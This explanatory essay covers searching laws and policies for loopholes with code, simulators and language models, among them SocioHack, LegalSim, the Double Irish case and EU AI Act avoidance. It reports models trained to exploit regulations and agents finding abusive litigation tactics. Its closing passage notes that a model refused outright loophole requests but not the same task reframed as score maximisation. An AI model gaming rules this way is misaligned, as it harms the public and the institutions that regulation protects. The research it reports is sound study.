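Merigoux and colleagues used a proof assistant to prove that the most delicate step of Catala's compiler preserves a program's meaning, but the proof does not cover the translation from statute to code. In a small study, 18 French law students with no programming experience read the code for part of section 121, in which the researchers had reversed a comparison. After a short introduction and a question session, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law says. Only two of the seven spotted the error. The researchers found this encouraging after a two-hour course, and the students did not know American tax law. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a lawyer's approval as proof that a translation is correct.

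Official use is better documented for Mlang, a related tool, than for Catala. Mlang is a compiler for the language in which the French tax authority writes its income-tax rules. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code*, an earlier paper with the same lead author, presents Mlang and reports that the authority was moving its production system to it. OCaml's *package catala* describes Catala as a research project from Inria, France's national institute for computer science.

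### Searching for tax plans

Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, built a program that searches law translated into code for ways to avoid tax. Their test case was the "Double Irish with the Dutch Sandwich", a scheme that multinational companies used from about 2000 to 2020 to avoid billions of dollars in tax.

A state in their model records, for each company in a group, the country it operates in, the country its managers run it from, its parent company, and the patents or other intellectual property it owns or rents. A company can change the state by creating a subsidiary, renting its intellectual property to another company in the group, or transferring ownership of it, which the model allows only once. The guards on these actions are Prolog rules based on company law, each labelled with its legal source. Creating a subsidiary has different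 effects under different rules, because the European tradition locates a company where it operates, while the British tradition gives more weight to where its managers run it.

In the model, a group with the right to use the patent earns $700 million in the United States, $300 million in Germany, $100 million in the Netherlands and $30 million in Ireland. Bermuda is included only as a tax haven. A company that rents out the patent can charge 90% of the renter's revenue, so the German subsidiary can pay $270 million to a Dutch company, leaving $30 million in Germany. If the Dutch company rents the patent from an Irish one, $243 million of this moves on to Ireland. The tax bill depends on which deductions and exemptions apply to each payment, and the program always uses the largest reduction available. A plan's score is the group's profit after tax, minus the cost of setting up the structure.

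The search is a randomised form of best-first search. The standard form always continues from the most promising state found so far, whereas this program chooses states at random, using a mixture of two preferences, one for states a few steps from the start and one for states with high scores. The first preference has a weight of 1/(1 + 0.01t) in round t. This falls from 1 at the start to two thirds in round 50, so the search keeps exploring ordinary plans, which Fratrič and colleagues needed to compare with the profitable ones.

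To detect a loophole, they used a metamorphic relation, like the check that a customer gets no more money by splitting a refund. They kept only the plans in which the group earned revenue in all four main countries. They considered these plans economically equivalent, so all should leave roughly the same profit after tax. But when they sorted the plans by score, the scores fell in sharp steps. The program split the list at the steepest drops and counted how often the plans in each part relied on each law.

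Plans in the most profitable group used each of two Dutch provisions 2.9 times on average, compared with 0.6 times or less in the other three groups. These provisions govern relations between the Netherlands and low-tax jurisdictions such as Bermuda, and they form the Dutch part of the scheme. The counts did not reveal the Irish part. British-style incorporation was somewhat more common in the top group, but Fratrič and colleagues did not consider this sufficient evidence.

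They found the Irish part with a second program, which looked for rules that separate the most profitable plans from the rest. Its strongest rules described the core of the scheme, a company that operates in Ireland but is managed from Bermuda, and that rents the patent to a Dutch company, which rents it on to the others. About 83% of the plans the rules picked out were in fact high-profit. The paper also reports that the rules caught 99.4% of all high-profit plans, but its combined accuracy score is consistent only with 67%, so two of its labels are probably swapped.

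Finding this scheme cannot show how many others the search would miss, just as finding a single planted fault cannot. This was also easier than finding a new scheme, because the researchers had chosen five countries and about a dozen legal sources that included everything the scheme needed. People had also formalised the rules. Language models could translate some descriptions into the program's format, but not reliably enough to supply the rules. Later that year, Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger (2025) reported more hopeful results in *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs*. They had models write Catala code and concluded that automating the work looks feasible.

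The relation can also raise false alarms. Governments sometimes tax similar businesses differently on purpose, for example to attract research laboratories. A jump in the scores then reflects a policy, so someone has to find out what the legislature intended. Fratrič and colleagues leave it to people to change the law, for related reasons. A rule that blocks every highly profitable plan may also block legitimate ones, and the search covers only a sample of plans under one reading of the law.

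### Schemes and audits that adapt to each other

The laws in this search stay fixed, and nobody audits the companies. In practice, tax authorities learn to recognise a scheme, and its users then change it. A co-evolutionary search models both sides by keeping one collection of avoidance schemes and another of audit rules. A scheme scores well if it saves tax without attracting an audit, and an audit rule scores well if it catches such schemes. The program copies the best of each with small random changes, then repeats the process.

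The shop could run a similar search on its refunds. If it checked every order with more than two refunds, the surviving schemes would use two large refunds. If it then checked large refunds instead, schemes with many small refunds would return. This cycle may repeat, so a tester needs to keep old schemes and retry them against each new set of checks.

Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues applied co-evolution to tax in *Detecting tax evasion* (2016). Fratrič and colleagues credit them with showing that avoidance schemes can have an evolutionary structure. Fratrič and colleagues' program penalizes every additional step in a plan, whereas real tax planners sometimes add unnecessary steps to hide what they are doing. So an adapting auditor would also change which plans the program's search prefers.

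### Tests of tax software

A related kind of test checks whether software applies the law correctly. In *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software*, Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues (2022) tested OpenTaxSolver, a free program for completing US tax returns. They worked with tax experts to write 16 metamorphic relations between similar taxpayers. For example, a blind taxpayer should never do worse than a sighted one whose return is otherwise identical.

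Several relations concerned a credit for workers on low and moderate incomes. In 2020, married couples filing together could not receive it if their income was above $56,844. The tester generated pairs of couples above this limit, identical except that one claimed the credit, and checked that both got the same result. The 2020 version of the program failed all 18,258 tests because it granted the credit without checking the income limit. The tester ran for 15 minutes on each relation and usually found the first failure within seconds.

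The 2018 and 2019 versions passed every test. The 2020 version let married people filing separately claim the credit, although the law excluded them, and about 82% of those tests failed. The 2021 version passed even though nobody had corrected the program, because Congress had changed the rules so that these taxpayers could qualify and the old behaviour no longer violated the relation.

In these tests the law is the specification, so they cannot find loopholes in the law itself.

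### A simulated court

*LegalSim* (Badhe, 2025) extends the search to court procedure. Two simulated parties take turns choosing from 13 actions, such as requesting documents, filing a motion or offering to settle. A file of coded rules determines what each action costs and which others it blocks. For example, filing for bankruptcy blocks motions and document requests for 60 steps. The judge is a set of probabilities. A permissive judge grants 65% of motions and has a sanction tendency of 0.25, compared with 35% and 0.70 for a strict judge.

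Badhe compared four ways of choosing moves. The first followed a fixed set of handwritten rules, and the second asked the language model GPT-4o for each move. The third used a contextual bandit to learn which general tactic to use and had GPT-4o choose the specific move. The fourth used PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, to learn moves directly. The exploit score in the table is higher when a party raises its opponent's costs, causes delay or pushes for settlement with a weak case.

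| Method | Win rate (a settlement counts as half) | Rating when every method played every other | Average exploit score as plaintiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 74.2% | −97.6 | 1.3 |
| Contextual bandit | 57.1% | 99.6 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o alone | 43.3% | 95.9 | 15.8 |
| Handwritten rules | 25.4% | −97.9 | 40.0 |

PPO had the highest win rate, but the bandit had the highest rating, and PPO was almost level with the handwritten rules at the bottom of the ratings. A likely reason is that PPO had trained only against the handwritten rules, so it may have learned to beat one weak opponent. In this simulation, the handwritten rules had by far the highest exploit score but won least often.

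Badhe reports that the parties discovered abusive tactics by themselves. In one example, a party repeatedly requested documents to increase the other side's costs and made settlement offers in between, all within the rules. But PPO's training directly rewarded it for increasing the opponent's burden, and GPT-4o's instructions gave a bankruptcy filing as an example of a good way to cause delay. Finding these tactics is therefore weak evidence that the search can discover unknown ones.

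Badhe invented the costs and probabilities, and acknowledges that nobody has checked the results against real court cases. Changing the costs and burdens by up to 20% in either direction produced average exploit scores from 22.0 to 32.2. Badhe also says that stricter sanctions reliably reduced abuse, but in the paper's own figures the average score was 24.6 when the judge's tendency to impose sanctions was 0.10, and 25.7 when it was 0.90. The simulation could help a court compare draft rules if someone first measured what each step costs the parties and how real judges respond.

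### Whose reading the search explores

Each of these searches examines somebody's interpretation of the law. The refund program, for instance, counts the 30 days from the order date. If the staff policy says only "within 30 days", a customer whose parcel took six weeks to arrive can argue that the period began on delivery. A search of the program will not find this argument, because the programmer had already chosen the order date as the starting point.

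The other reading can produce a loophole that exists only in the code. If the program counts from delivery, a search might find that a customer who pays but never collects the parcel can ask for a refund years later. A manager would probably refuse, and a court might agree that the policy was never meant to allow this.

Some of the hardest legal questions also arise before the program runs. The code for section 121 takes as input the periods in which the seller used the house as a main home. If the seller spent every weekday in another city, someone has to decide what to enter. In Fratrič and colleagues' model, a company's management is either in Bermuda or not, but a tax authority might argue that the directors made their decisions in Dublin. A scheme that depends on such an argument works only if the argument holds up, and the search cannot evaluate whether it does.

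Supporters of coding laws reply that it exposes ambiguity early, while legislators can still change the text. Sergot and colleagues argued in 1986 that drafters could test rules before they came into force, and that much of the benefit comes from writing the rules in logical form, even if no computer runs them. Merigoux and colleagues needed four two-hour sessions with lawyers to code about 15% of section 121, because they considered every situation that could arise. They also found that French agencies already have to settle questions of interpretation, but late in the process. Lawyers write a description of the law for programmers, who spend hours on the phone asking what it means. If lawyers and programmers write the code together, they at least record their decisions next to the legal text.

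This is a good reply for questions that programmers must answer to write the code, such as how long two years is or on what date an abandoned baby becomes a citizen. It is weaker for questions they can overlook. The programmer could not write d ≤ 30 without deciding about day 30, but could easily write it without thinking about late parcels. Differential testing of two separately coded versions would reveal such a question only if the teams had answered it differently.

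A search can also try several readings of a law. Fratrič and colleagues designed their system so that users can add alternative versions of a rule and see which tax plans each one allows. If a law has ten independent ambiguities with two readings each, there are 1,024 versions to search, which a computer can manage for a small model. If a plan works under only one version, drafters can see which phrase to clarify. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computation, lists resolving ambiguities through software testing among Catala's claimed benefits. Testing can show that a family would receive different amounts under two readings, but the legislature, the agency or a court still has to choose between them.

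## Testing laws and institutions as written and practised

Most laws and workplace rules are never turned into code. They are written in ordinary words that do not settle every case, and clerks, officials and judges apply them. A tester looking for loopholes therefore has no program to run, and often cannot tell from the text alone whether a suspected loophole would work.

### Open texture

Suppose the shop's staff policy requires customers to "return the goods" before they get a refund. For years nobody doubts what this means, until the shop starts selling sewing patterns as downloads and a customer who has deleted the file asks for a refund. The policy's author never thought about files, so the clerk cannot tell from the wording whether deleting one counts as returning it.

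The philosopher Friedrich Waismann described this problem, open texture, in 1945. A word has open texture when its meaning doesn't settle whether it applies to some unforeseen cases. This differs from vagueness, since a vague word such as "heap" lacks a sharp limit even in everyday use. People use "gold" quite definitely, and would hesitate only over something strange, such as a metal that passed every chemical test for gold but gave off a new kind of radiation.

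Waismann thought that most empirical concepts, though not all, have open texture (*Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument*, 2023). He argued that nobody can foresee every situation in which a word might apply, so no set of rules can fix its use in all of them (*Open Texture*). The shop can define "return" to include deleting a file, but then a clerk may have to decide whether a customer who kept a printout has really deleted the pattern. *Open Textured Terms and the Place of Discretion in Law and Ethics* (1982) calls open-textured words "permanently potentially vague".

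*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* argues that Waismann did not properly separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. The word "return" may have no settled application to a file, or it may have one that nobody has worked out yet. The difference matters to philosophers, but the clerk has to pay or refuse in either case.

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart brought open texture into the theory of law. His best-known example is a rule that prohibits vehicles in a park. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) traces the example through a 1958 debate. An ordinary car falls within what Hart called the core of the rule, while bicycles and roller skates fall in a surrounding "penumbra" of uncertain cases. Hart was answering the legal realists, who stressed how uncertain legal rules are. He thought many of them had been misled by difficult appeals, which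 are a poor sample of how law works because people seldom go to court over clear cases. For the same reason, a tester cannot use the number of reported disputes as a failure rate for a law.

Lon Fuller, Hart's opponent in the debate, attacked the idea of a core. He imagined patriots who want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller thought nobody could tell whether the rule covered it without asking what the rule was for. Hart thought judges had to use their discretion in the penumbra, much as a legislator would, whereas Fuller expected the rule's purpose to guide them.

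### A verdict that comes after the act

Recognising a loophole requires judging both the wording of a rule and its purpose. In the refund program, an assertion can check r ≤ p immediately after each payment. For a rule written in words, the oracle is usually an official or a court that decides only after somebody has acted. In COHUBICOL's example, a visitor arrives at Hart's park on a scooter, concludes that the rule is about dangerous vehicles such as cars, and rides in. A police officer then reads the rule differently and issues a fine.

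Nobody can be sure in advance how much weight a court will give to purpose. Schauer thinks Hart took his example from a 1931 case in which the US Supreme Court had to decide whether an aeroplane was a vehicle under a law against taking stolen vehicles across state lines. The reasons for such a law apply to stolen aeroplanes as well as stolen cars, but the court held that the law did not cover aeroplanes.

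Some tax laws explicitly tell officials to consider purpose. A general anti-avoidance rule lets a tax authority or court cancel the tax saving from an arrangement that follows every specific provision but abuses them as a whole. A plan found by searching tax law written as computer code could therefore be correct at every step and still lose its tax saving, perhaps years after a company adopted it.

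A tester who searches the text can only produce candidates for such a decision. Giving the same case to several officials separately can provide an early indication. If seven of ten clerks would refund the deleted sewing pattern and three would refuse, the shop knows that its policy leaves the case open, but it still has to choose an answer.

### Policies for customer service

Written policies are the easiest of these rules to test, because a single organisation writes and applies them and can change them. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, audited the policies in τ²-bench, a set of tests in which AI agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop. The benchmark compares each agent's actions with a single sequence that an annotator chose in advance as correct. This works only if the policy determines a single correct answer.

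Cao asked whether each clause covers the situation, whether it settles borderline cases, whether it is clear how it combines with other clauses, and whether it relies on something the policy never defines. Before looking at any test results, Cao read the policies this way and found 17 points where a competent agent could defend more than one action, 15 in the airline's policy and two in the shop's.

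Three language models then attempted each of the 164 tasks four times, for a total of 1,968 runs. When a run failed, Cao checked whether the agent had relied on an ambiguous clause in a way a competent person could defend. Five of the 17 points affected results, in seven of the 50 airline tasks and none of the 114 retail tasks.

One airline clause allows compensation "after confirming facts and changing or cancelling" a booking. The agents generally took this to mean that the customer had to change or cancel first, but the annotator did not. In the two tasks that depended on this clause, the agents matched the annotator in one of 24 runs.

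Another ambiguity comes from combining two permissions. The airline does not let customers change a basic economy flight, but it lets them upgrade to a better cabin, where changes are allowed. The policy does not specify whether someone may upgrade in order to make a change. Some agents did this and others refused. The benchmark's next version, τ³-bench, made the workaround correct in one task and incorrect in another by giving the simulated customers different instructions. Its developers did not change the policy, so the same ambiguity will arise in the next task that involves an upgrade.

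The retail policy has gaps too. Staff may modify an order once, but the text does not specify whether a failed attempt counts. The question never arises in practice, because the first successful change moves the order out of "pending" status and the software then rejects further changes. The airline's software checks less, and its policy warns agents that the system does not verify whether a customer qualifies for a cancellation or compensation. Cao suggests that complicated policies are harder to enforce in software, which leaves more decisions to the agent, but acknowledges that two examples cannot separate the effect of a complicated policy from that of permissive software.

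The models succeeded in 37% of runs on the affected tasks and 51% on the others. Ambiguity is a plausible cause, but a task could count as affected only if at least one run had failed, which would produce some difference by itself. The gap was 32 points for GPT-5 and about five for each of the other two models. With only seven affected tasks, GPT-5's larger gap may reflect which readings the annotator happened to choose.

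The same four questions apply to the shop's refund policy. Suppose the policy also lets customers exchange an item for another of the same price, and the clerk does this by cancelling the order and creating a new one. A customer who exchanges a coat on day 29 then has an order that is 0 days old. If the 30 days start again, the customer can keep the right to a refund by making further exchanges for as long as the shop has coats to exchange. Each step is permitted, but the policy has no rule on combining them. The shop could fix this in its software by copying the original date to the new order. Where a branch records exchanges in a paper book, the shop has to amend the policy and rely on the staff to follow it.

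### Regulations in a simulator

Some people subject to a regulation will look for ways around it. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model would do the same if it was rewarded only for doing well under the rules. Their collection, SocioHack, contains 72 simulated settings. For 32 of them, the researchers took a real regulation and removed the amendments that had closed a known loophole. Another 20 contain loopholes the researchers planted, and the last 20 move those planted loopholes to invented worlds such as a magical academy.

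For the shop, the model would receive the refund policy and a scoring rule, perhaps one point for each unit of money gained and a large deduction for a closed account. It would then write a plan in ordinary prose. The simulator, a second language model called Gemini 3 Flash, matches the plan to a fixed list of actions, works out their effects from written rules about the setting, and calculates the score. The model being trained never sees the list of actions or the rules about their effects.

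In each of ten rounds, the model writes six plans. A plan that breaks a rule added during the search gets no reward. The others get a larger reward if they beat the best score so far and if they rank high among the six. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to write plans like those with high rewards. Whenever a plan succeeds, a language model writes a new rule to block it, which is added to the instructions for the next round.

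Liu and colleagues write that fuzzing, formal verification and red-teaming depend on technical systems with well-defined state spaces. Their own method supplies such a state space through a simulator with fixed actions, recorded quantities and rules for changing them. The simulator is therefore a transition system, with a language model that translates prose into actions. It has no official who can decide that a plan abuses the regulation.

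To score the search, Gemini 3 Flash also judges whether each plan concerns the same loophole as any of the historical patches. Recall is the share of patches that at least one plan matches, and precision is the share of plans that match at least one patch. On the 32 real regulations, the trained model reached 61.25% recall and 90.85% precision. With the same number of plans, the untrained model reached 53.75% recall and 84.34% precision.

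Two people checked 100 of the judge's decisions, with a third to settle disagreements, and they agreed with the judge in 93. This is good agreement, given that the first two people agreed with each other only 83% of the time. Precision is easier to achieve than it sounds, because a plan that mentions many tricks needs to match only one patch. In a setting about airline tickets, a single plan matched nine of the ten patches.

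A model may learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes instead of the regulation. People accepted 89.8% of the simulator's translations from plans into actions as reasonable. Liu and colleagues also asked the model which of two plans would score higher, and it was right only 53.7% of the time. They take this as evidence that the model had not learned what the simulator rewards, but the evidence is weak because training can make a model produce what a scorer rewards without enabling it to predict the scores.

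### Whether the model remembered the loopholes

The real regulations in SocioHack came from news reports, forums and policy documents, and the language model may have been trained on the same material. The airline plan recommends "hidden city" ticketing, the usual name for buying a ticket to a more distant city and leaving at the connection. A model that derived the trick from the rules alone would be unlikely to use that name.

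In a setting about US drug patents, the search produced rules in roughly the order the country adopted them. The first limited how often a patent holder could delay a rival's approval, as Congress did in 2003. Later ones restricted payments to rivals for staying out of the market. The Supreme Court opened such payments to antitrust challenge in 2013. The search then produced restrictions that Congress had debated but not passed by 2026. Liu and colleagues describe the matching order only as a tendency. They present the restrictions not yet passed as a sign that the search can go beyond enacted reforms, though the debates about them are public too.

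The invented worlds give better evidence because a model cannot have read about loopholes in a setting made up for the test, such as an interstellar alliance. The table shows recall in each kind of setting.

| Method | Real regulations | Planted loopholes | Invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling, no training | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Repeated prompting with the new rules, no training | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
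| Evolutionary search over plans | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

Every method found at least about half of the patches in the invented worlds, so the model can find loopholes without having memorised the particular case. It may still have recognised the type of loophole, because the researchers built the planted ones from ten familiar patterns, such as staying just below a threshold.

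The table gives much less support to the idea that reinforcement learning makes the model good at this. Training improved results by 7.5 percentage points on the real regulations, but plain sampling did better by 8.5 points in the invented worlds. However, models trained on the real regulations later beat those trained directly on the other settings by more than 15 points. This suggests that training can teach a general skill, although the figure is for the best of several saved versions of the model. Prior knowledge could therefore explain much of the 61.25%. A cleaner test would be to use regulations written after the model's training ended and wait for people to find the loopholes.

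### A patch for every loophole

Liu and colleagues extended the search from ten rounds to 100 in five of the real settings. The longer search found 12 to 65 distinct loopholes in each setting and kept finding them late in the run, although most of the highest scores came early. Later plans often reused earlier mechanisms with wording that avoided the new rules.

The refund policy shows why this happens. Suppose a customer gets a full refund and then persuades a clerk to add a goodwill credit of 60, so the shop forbids goodwill credits after a full refund. The next customer asks for a discount code, and the one after that for free delivery on five orders. Each rule blocks one form of payment but leaves the cause in place, which is that staff can give away value without anyone adding up the total. A limit on that total would end the sequence but also block some reasonable payments.

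Multiplying the penalties by 20 delayed the first loophole but had little effect on how many the model eventually found. It is less clear whether the model would keep finding loopholes indefinitely. In four of the five long runs, no plan passed the checks in the last round. The rules may have closed every loophole by then, or six plans may have been too few to find the next one.

### Flaws planted in statutes

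A statute may depend on definitions and exceptions spread across several acts, and no simulator calculates what happens when someone relies on them. Sadler and Sherburn (2025), in *Legal Zero-Days*, tested whether language models could trace such connections. In software, a zero-day is a vulnerability that defenders have had no time to fix. Sadler and Sherburn define a legal zero-day as a newly discovered flaw in the law that disrupts government or society as soon as someone points it out and takes weeks or months to repair.

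Sadler and Sherburn's real example is Australia's dual-citizenship crisis of 2017. Section 44(i) of the constitution had barred dual citizens from Parliament since 1901, but some members held a second citizenship under another country's law, often without knowing it. Sadler and Sherburn report that the discovery of these cases forced out the Deputy Prime Minister, threatened the government's majority and disrupted its work for about 18 months.

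This was closer to a dormant fault than a loophole, since nobody had followed the rule's wording to defeat its purpose. The rule and the foreign citizenship laws had coexisted for decades, and the failure came to light when people compared them. Some members resigned, but the flaw did not take effect entirely by itself, because the High Court had to decide the disputed cases.

For each puzzle in the test, a lawyer took existing legislation and made small changes that looked reasonable but broke an important part of it. In one puzzle, the lawyer narrowed a few technical definitions so that the act no longer covered conduct it was meant to prohibit. Each puzzle took three to ten hours to write. The models received the original legislation and the altered act, and had to find the serious flaw as if they were reviewing the text before it became law. An AI judge compared their answers with the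 lawyer's explanation. It agreed with human graders on all 25 answers used to check it.

Sadler and Sherburn tested six models released in April and May 2025. The best, a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the flaw 10% of the time, with a margin of error of 13.5 percentage points, so its true rate could have been between zero and 23.5%. The other models' ranges overlapped with this one, so the test could not reliably rank them. Sadler and Sherburn expected lawyers to do much better, but reported no score for them.

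The puzzles were easier than real work in that the lawyers had shortened the legislation to the relevant parts, but harder in that a model got no credit for a genuine flaw the lawyer had not planted. More capable models have since replaced all six, so the 10% describes little more than the state of the art in spring 2025. Liu and colleagues cite *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, published in 2026 by Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, as evidence that leading models can find loopholes when given carefully designed prompts. SocioHack's higher figures do not measure progress since 2025, because its model had 60 attempts at each setting and many of the loopholes were already well known.

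Some failures can't be found by reading the law alone. Sadler and Sherburn mention that in 2013, New Zealand discovered that officials had been administering oaths of office incorrectly, which invalidated many appointments. A model that read only the statute could have confirmed that the rules on oaths were sound, but finding the failure required comparing those rules with what officials did.

### Avoiding the EU AI Act

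The European Union's AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024, gives companies a financial reason to look for loopholes. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates of up to €400,000 to bring one system into compliance. The heaviest fines reach €35 million or 7% of global revenue. A company can save the most by following the act's wording while avoiding as many of its duties as possible. Yew and colleagues call this "avoision", because it falls between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion.

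They group the strategies by how much of the act a company tries to escape, and give older examples from other fields for each group.

| Target | Earlier example | Possible strategy under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| The act's scope | Seed producers altered crops with radiation and chemicals, which EU rules on genetic modification did not cover | Have an employee pass on an AI system's advice, then argue that the system is not autonomous |
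| An exemption | Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research | Describe commercial development as research |
| A category with heavier duties | Chrysler imported a vehicle as a passenger car, then removed its rear seats so that it counted as a light truck | Train a model with slightly less computation than the threshold for "systemic risk" |

The strategies differ in how much they depend on interpretation. The act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A company that stays below this limit can point to an exact number, although regulators can still classify its model as a systemic risk on other grounds. Developers can also use a large model to train a smaller one that performs nearly as well and stays under the limit.

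The argument about the employee is weaker. The act's definition of an AI system covers "varying levels of autonomy" and lists recommendations among the outputs, so a court could easily decide that it includes a system that only advises people. Yew and colleagues noted in 2025 that courts had not yet interpreted the act and that some of their strategies might prove implausible.

One of their examples shows how such an argument can fail. When Google was sued under an Illinois law on biometric data, it argued that the law did not apply because the processing took place on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case, because people in Illinois had taken the photographs and uploaded them there. The drafters of the AI Act anticipated a similar argument and wrote in an explanatory passage that, to prevent circumvention, the act should cover foreign providers whose systems' output is intended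 for use in the EU. A company could still put a foreign employee between the system and its European customers, and argue that the customers receive the employee's decision instead of the system's output.

A red team can use the taxonomy as a list of attacks to try on a draft or a guideline. The taxonomy does not show how many companies use them, because Yew and colleagues found little evidence so early of companies avoiding the act and relied mostly on comparisons with older laws.

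### Loopholes and software vulnerabilities

Yew and colleagues build on the work of Schneier, a security researcher who compares loopholes in law with vulnerabilities in software, and tax lawyers and accountants with hackers. The comparison describes the search for loopholes well. Loopholes often come from two provisions that cause no trouble separately, like the airline's rules on upgrades and changes. The people who look for them want to profit, and a narrow repair may leave the mechanism in place. The differences between law and software matter more to someone who wants to run tests.

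A tester can run the refund program a thousand times, each time with a fresh order, but can't return a country to the day before a tax law took effect. Once a company has used a tax scheme, money has moved, other companies have signed contracts and a court may have set a precedent. Airport testers could repeat their attempts because one fake bomb hardly changes a checkpoint. A simulator such as SocioHack can also be restarted, but it replaces the institution with a model, so the tester has to show that real officials would respond as the model does.

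People also react to tests. Tax offices and the users of a scheme adapt to each other, and advisers who hear that a scheme worked will sell it to more clients, whereas running an attack on the refund program leaves its code unchanged. A failure rate measured before people adapt may be too high or too low a year later, so the rule of three is rarely useful here.

Laws are slow to repair. The Supreme Court ruled on payments to rivals ten years after the 2003 limit on delaying generic drugs, and Congress had still not acted on other tactics in 2026. Software fixes can be slow too, as the backlog of unpatched flaws from Anthropic's searches shows. But a maintainer can release a fix once it is ready, whereas a legislature has to find a majority for it, and those who profit from the loophole can lobby against it. Legislators may also have good reason to keep a loophole, since Yew and colleagues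 point out that exploitable loopholes sometimes lead to innovation that benefits society.

Law's main advantage over software is that officials can refuse to carry out an exploit. The faulty refund program pays the second 60 every time, but a manager who notices that a customer has exchanged the same coat four times can refuse, whatever the policy allows. Courts can also act afterwards by applying a general anti-avoidance rule to take back a tax saving, whereas patching the refund program does not recover the money it has already paid.

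This protection has drawbacks. Honest customers, like dishonest ones, cannot know what a manager will consider an abuse, and another manager may decide differently. Discretion also takes time. A clerk can think about the purpose of one unusual claim but not of 500 a day, and language models make plausible claims easy to write. Someone also has to notice the problem, which is hard when each exchange takes place at a different branch, because every clerk sees an ordinary request.

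### Testing a bill before it becomes law

Testing a law while it is still a draft removes several of these difficulties. Nobody has arranged their business around it, no money is at stake, and the drafters can change a sentence without repealing anything. Liu and colleagues propose using their method on rules before they take effect, and Sadler and Sherburn gave their models the role of reviewers for the office that drafts Australian legislation.

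A drafting office could combine the approaches in this section. Lawyers could ask Cao's four questions of each clause, and officials could independently decide the same invented cases to show where they disagree. A language model could play a company trying to minimise its costs under the draft. The office could also plant a few flaws, as Sadler and Sherburn did, to measure how many the reviewers catch.

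Someone would still have to check the findings. In SocioHack's real settings, 12.8% of the trained model's distinct plans matched no historical patch. These could be new loopholes or plans that no official would accept, and Liu and colleagues insist that legal experts verify such output before anyone acts on it. A drafter also has to avoid closing every gap with another exception, because each one adds words with open texture and new combinations to check. Amending the clause that causes several problems is usually better than adding a rule for each, as the contradictory repairs to the airline tests show.

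Publishing a loophole is easy to justify while the law is still a draft, because nobody can profit from it yet and public criticism may persuade legislators to fix it. Once the law is in force, anyone can use a published loophole until the legislature acts. Few legislatures could amend a statute within the 90 days that software developers usually get to fix a reported flaw. Announcing the amendment would also reveal the loophole while it was still open, unless the amendment took effect from that day.

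Keeping a loophole secret can also do harm, because advisers may already be selling it to clients who can afford them, while voters and smaller competitors don't know about it and so have no reason to demand a repair. Researchers have so far mostly avoided choosing between disclosure and secrecy by studying flaws that are harmless to reveal. Sadler and Sherburn planted the flaws they studied. Liu and colleagues used loopholes that were already public or invented, and they released their simulated settings but withheld detailed plans that could work against rules in force.

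Withholding the plans gives limited protection, because others can repeat the search. Liu and colleagues used an openly available model with 30 billion parameters. It often refused when they asked it outright to hack a system and find a loophole, but almost never refused when they gave it the same rules and a score to maximise.
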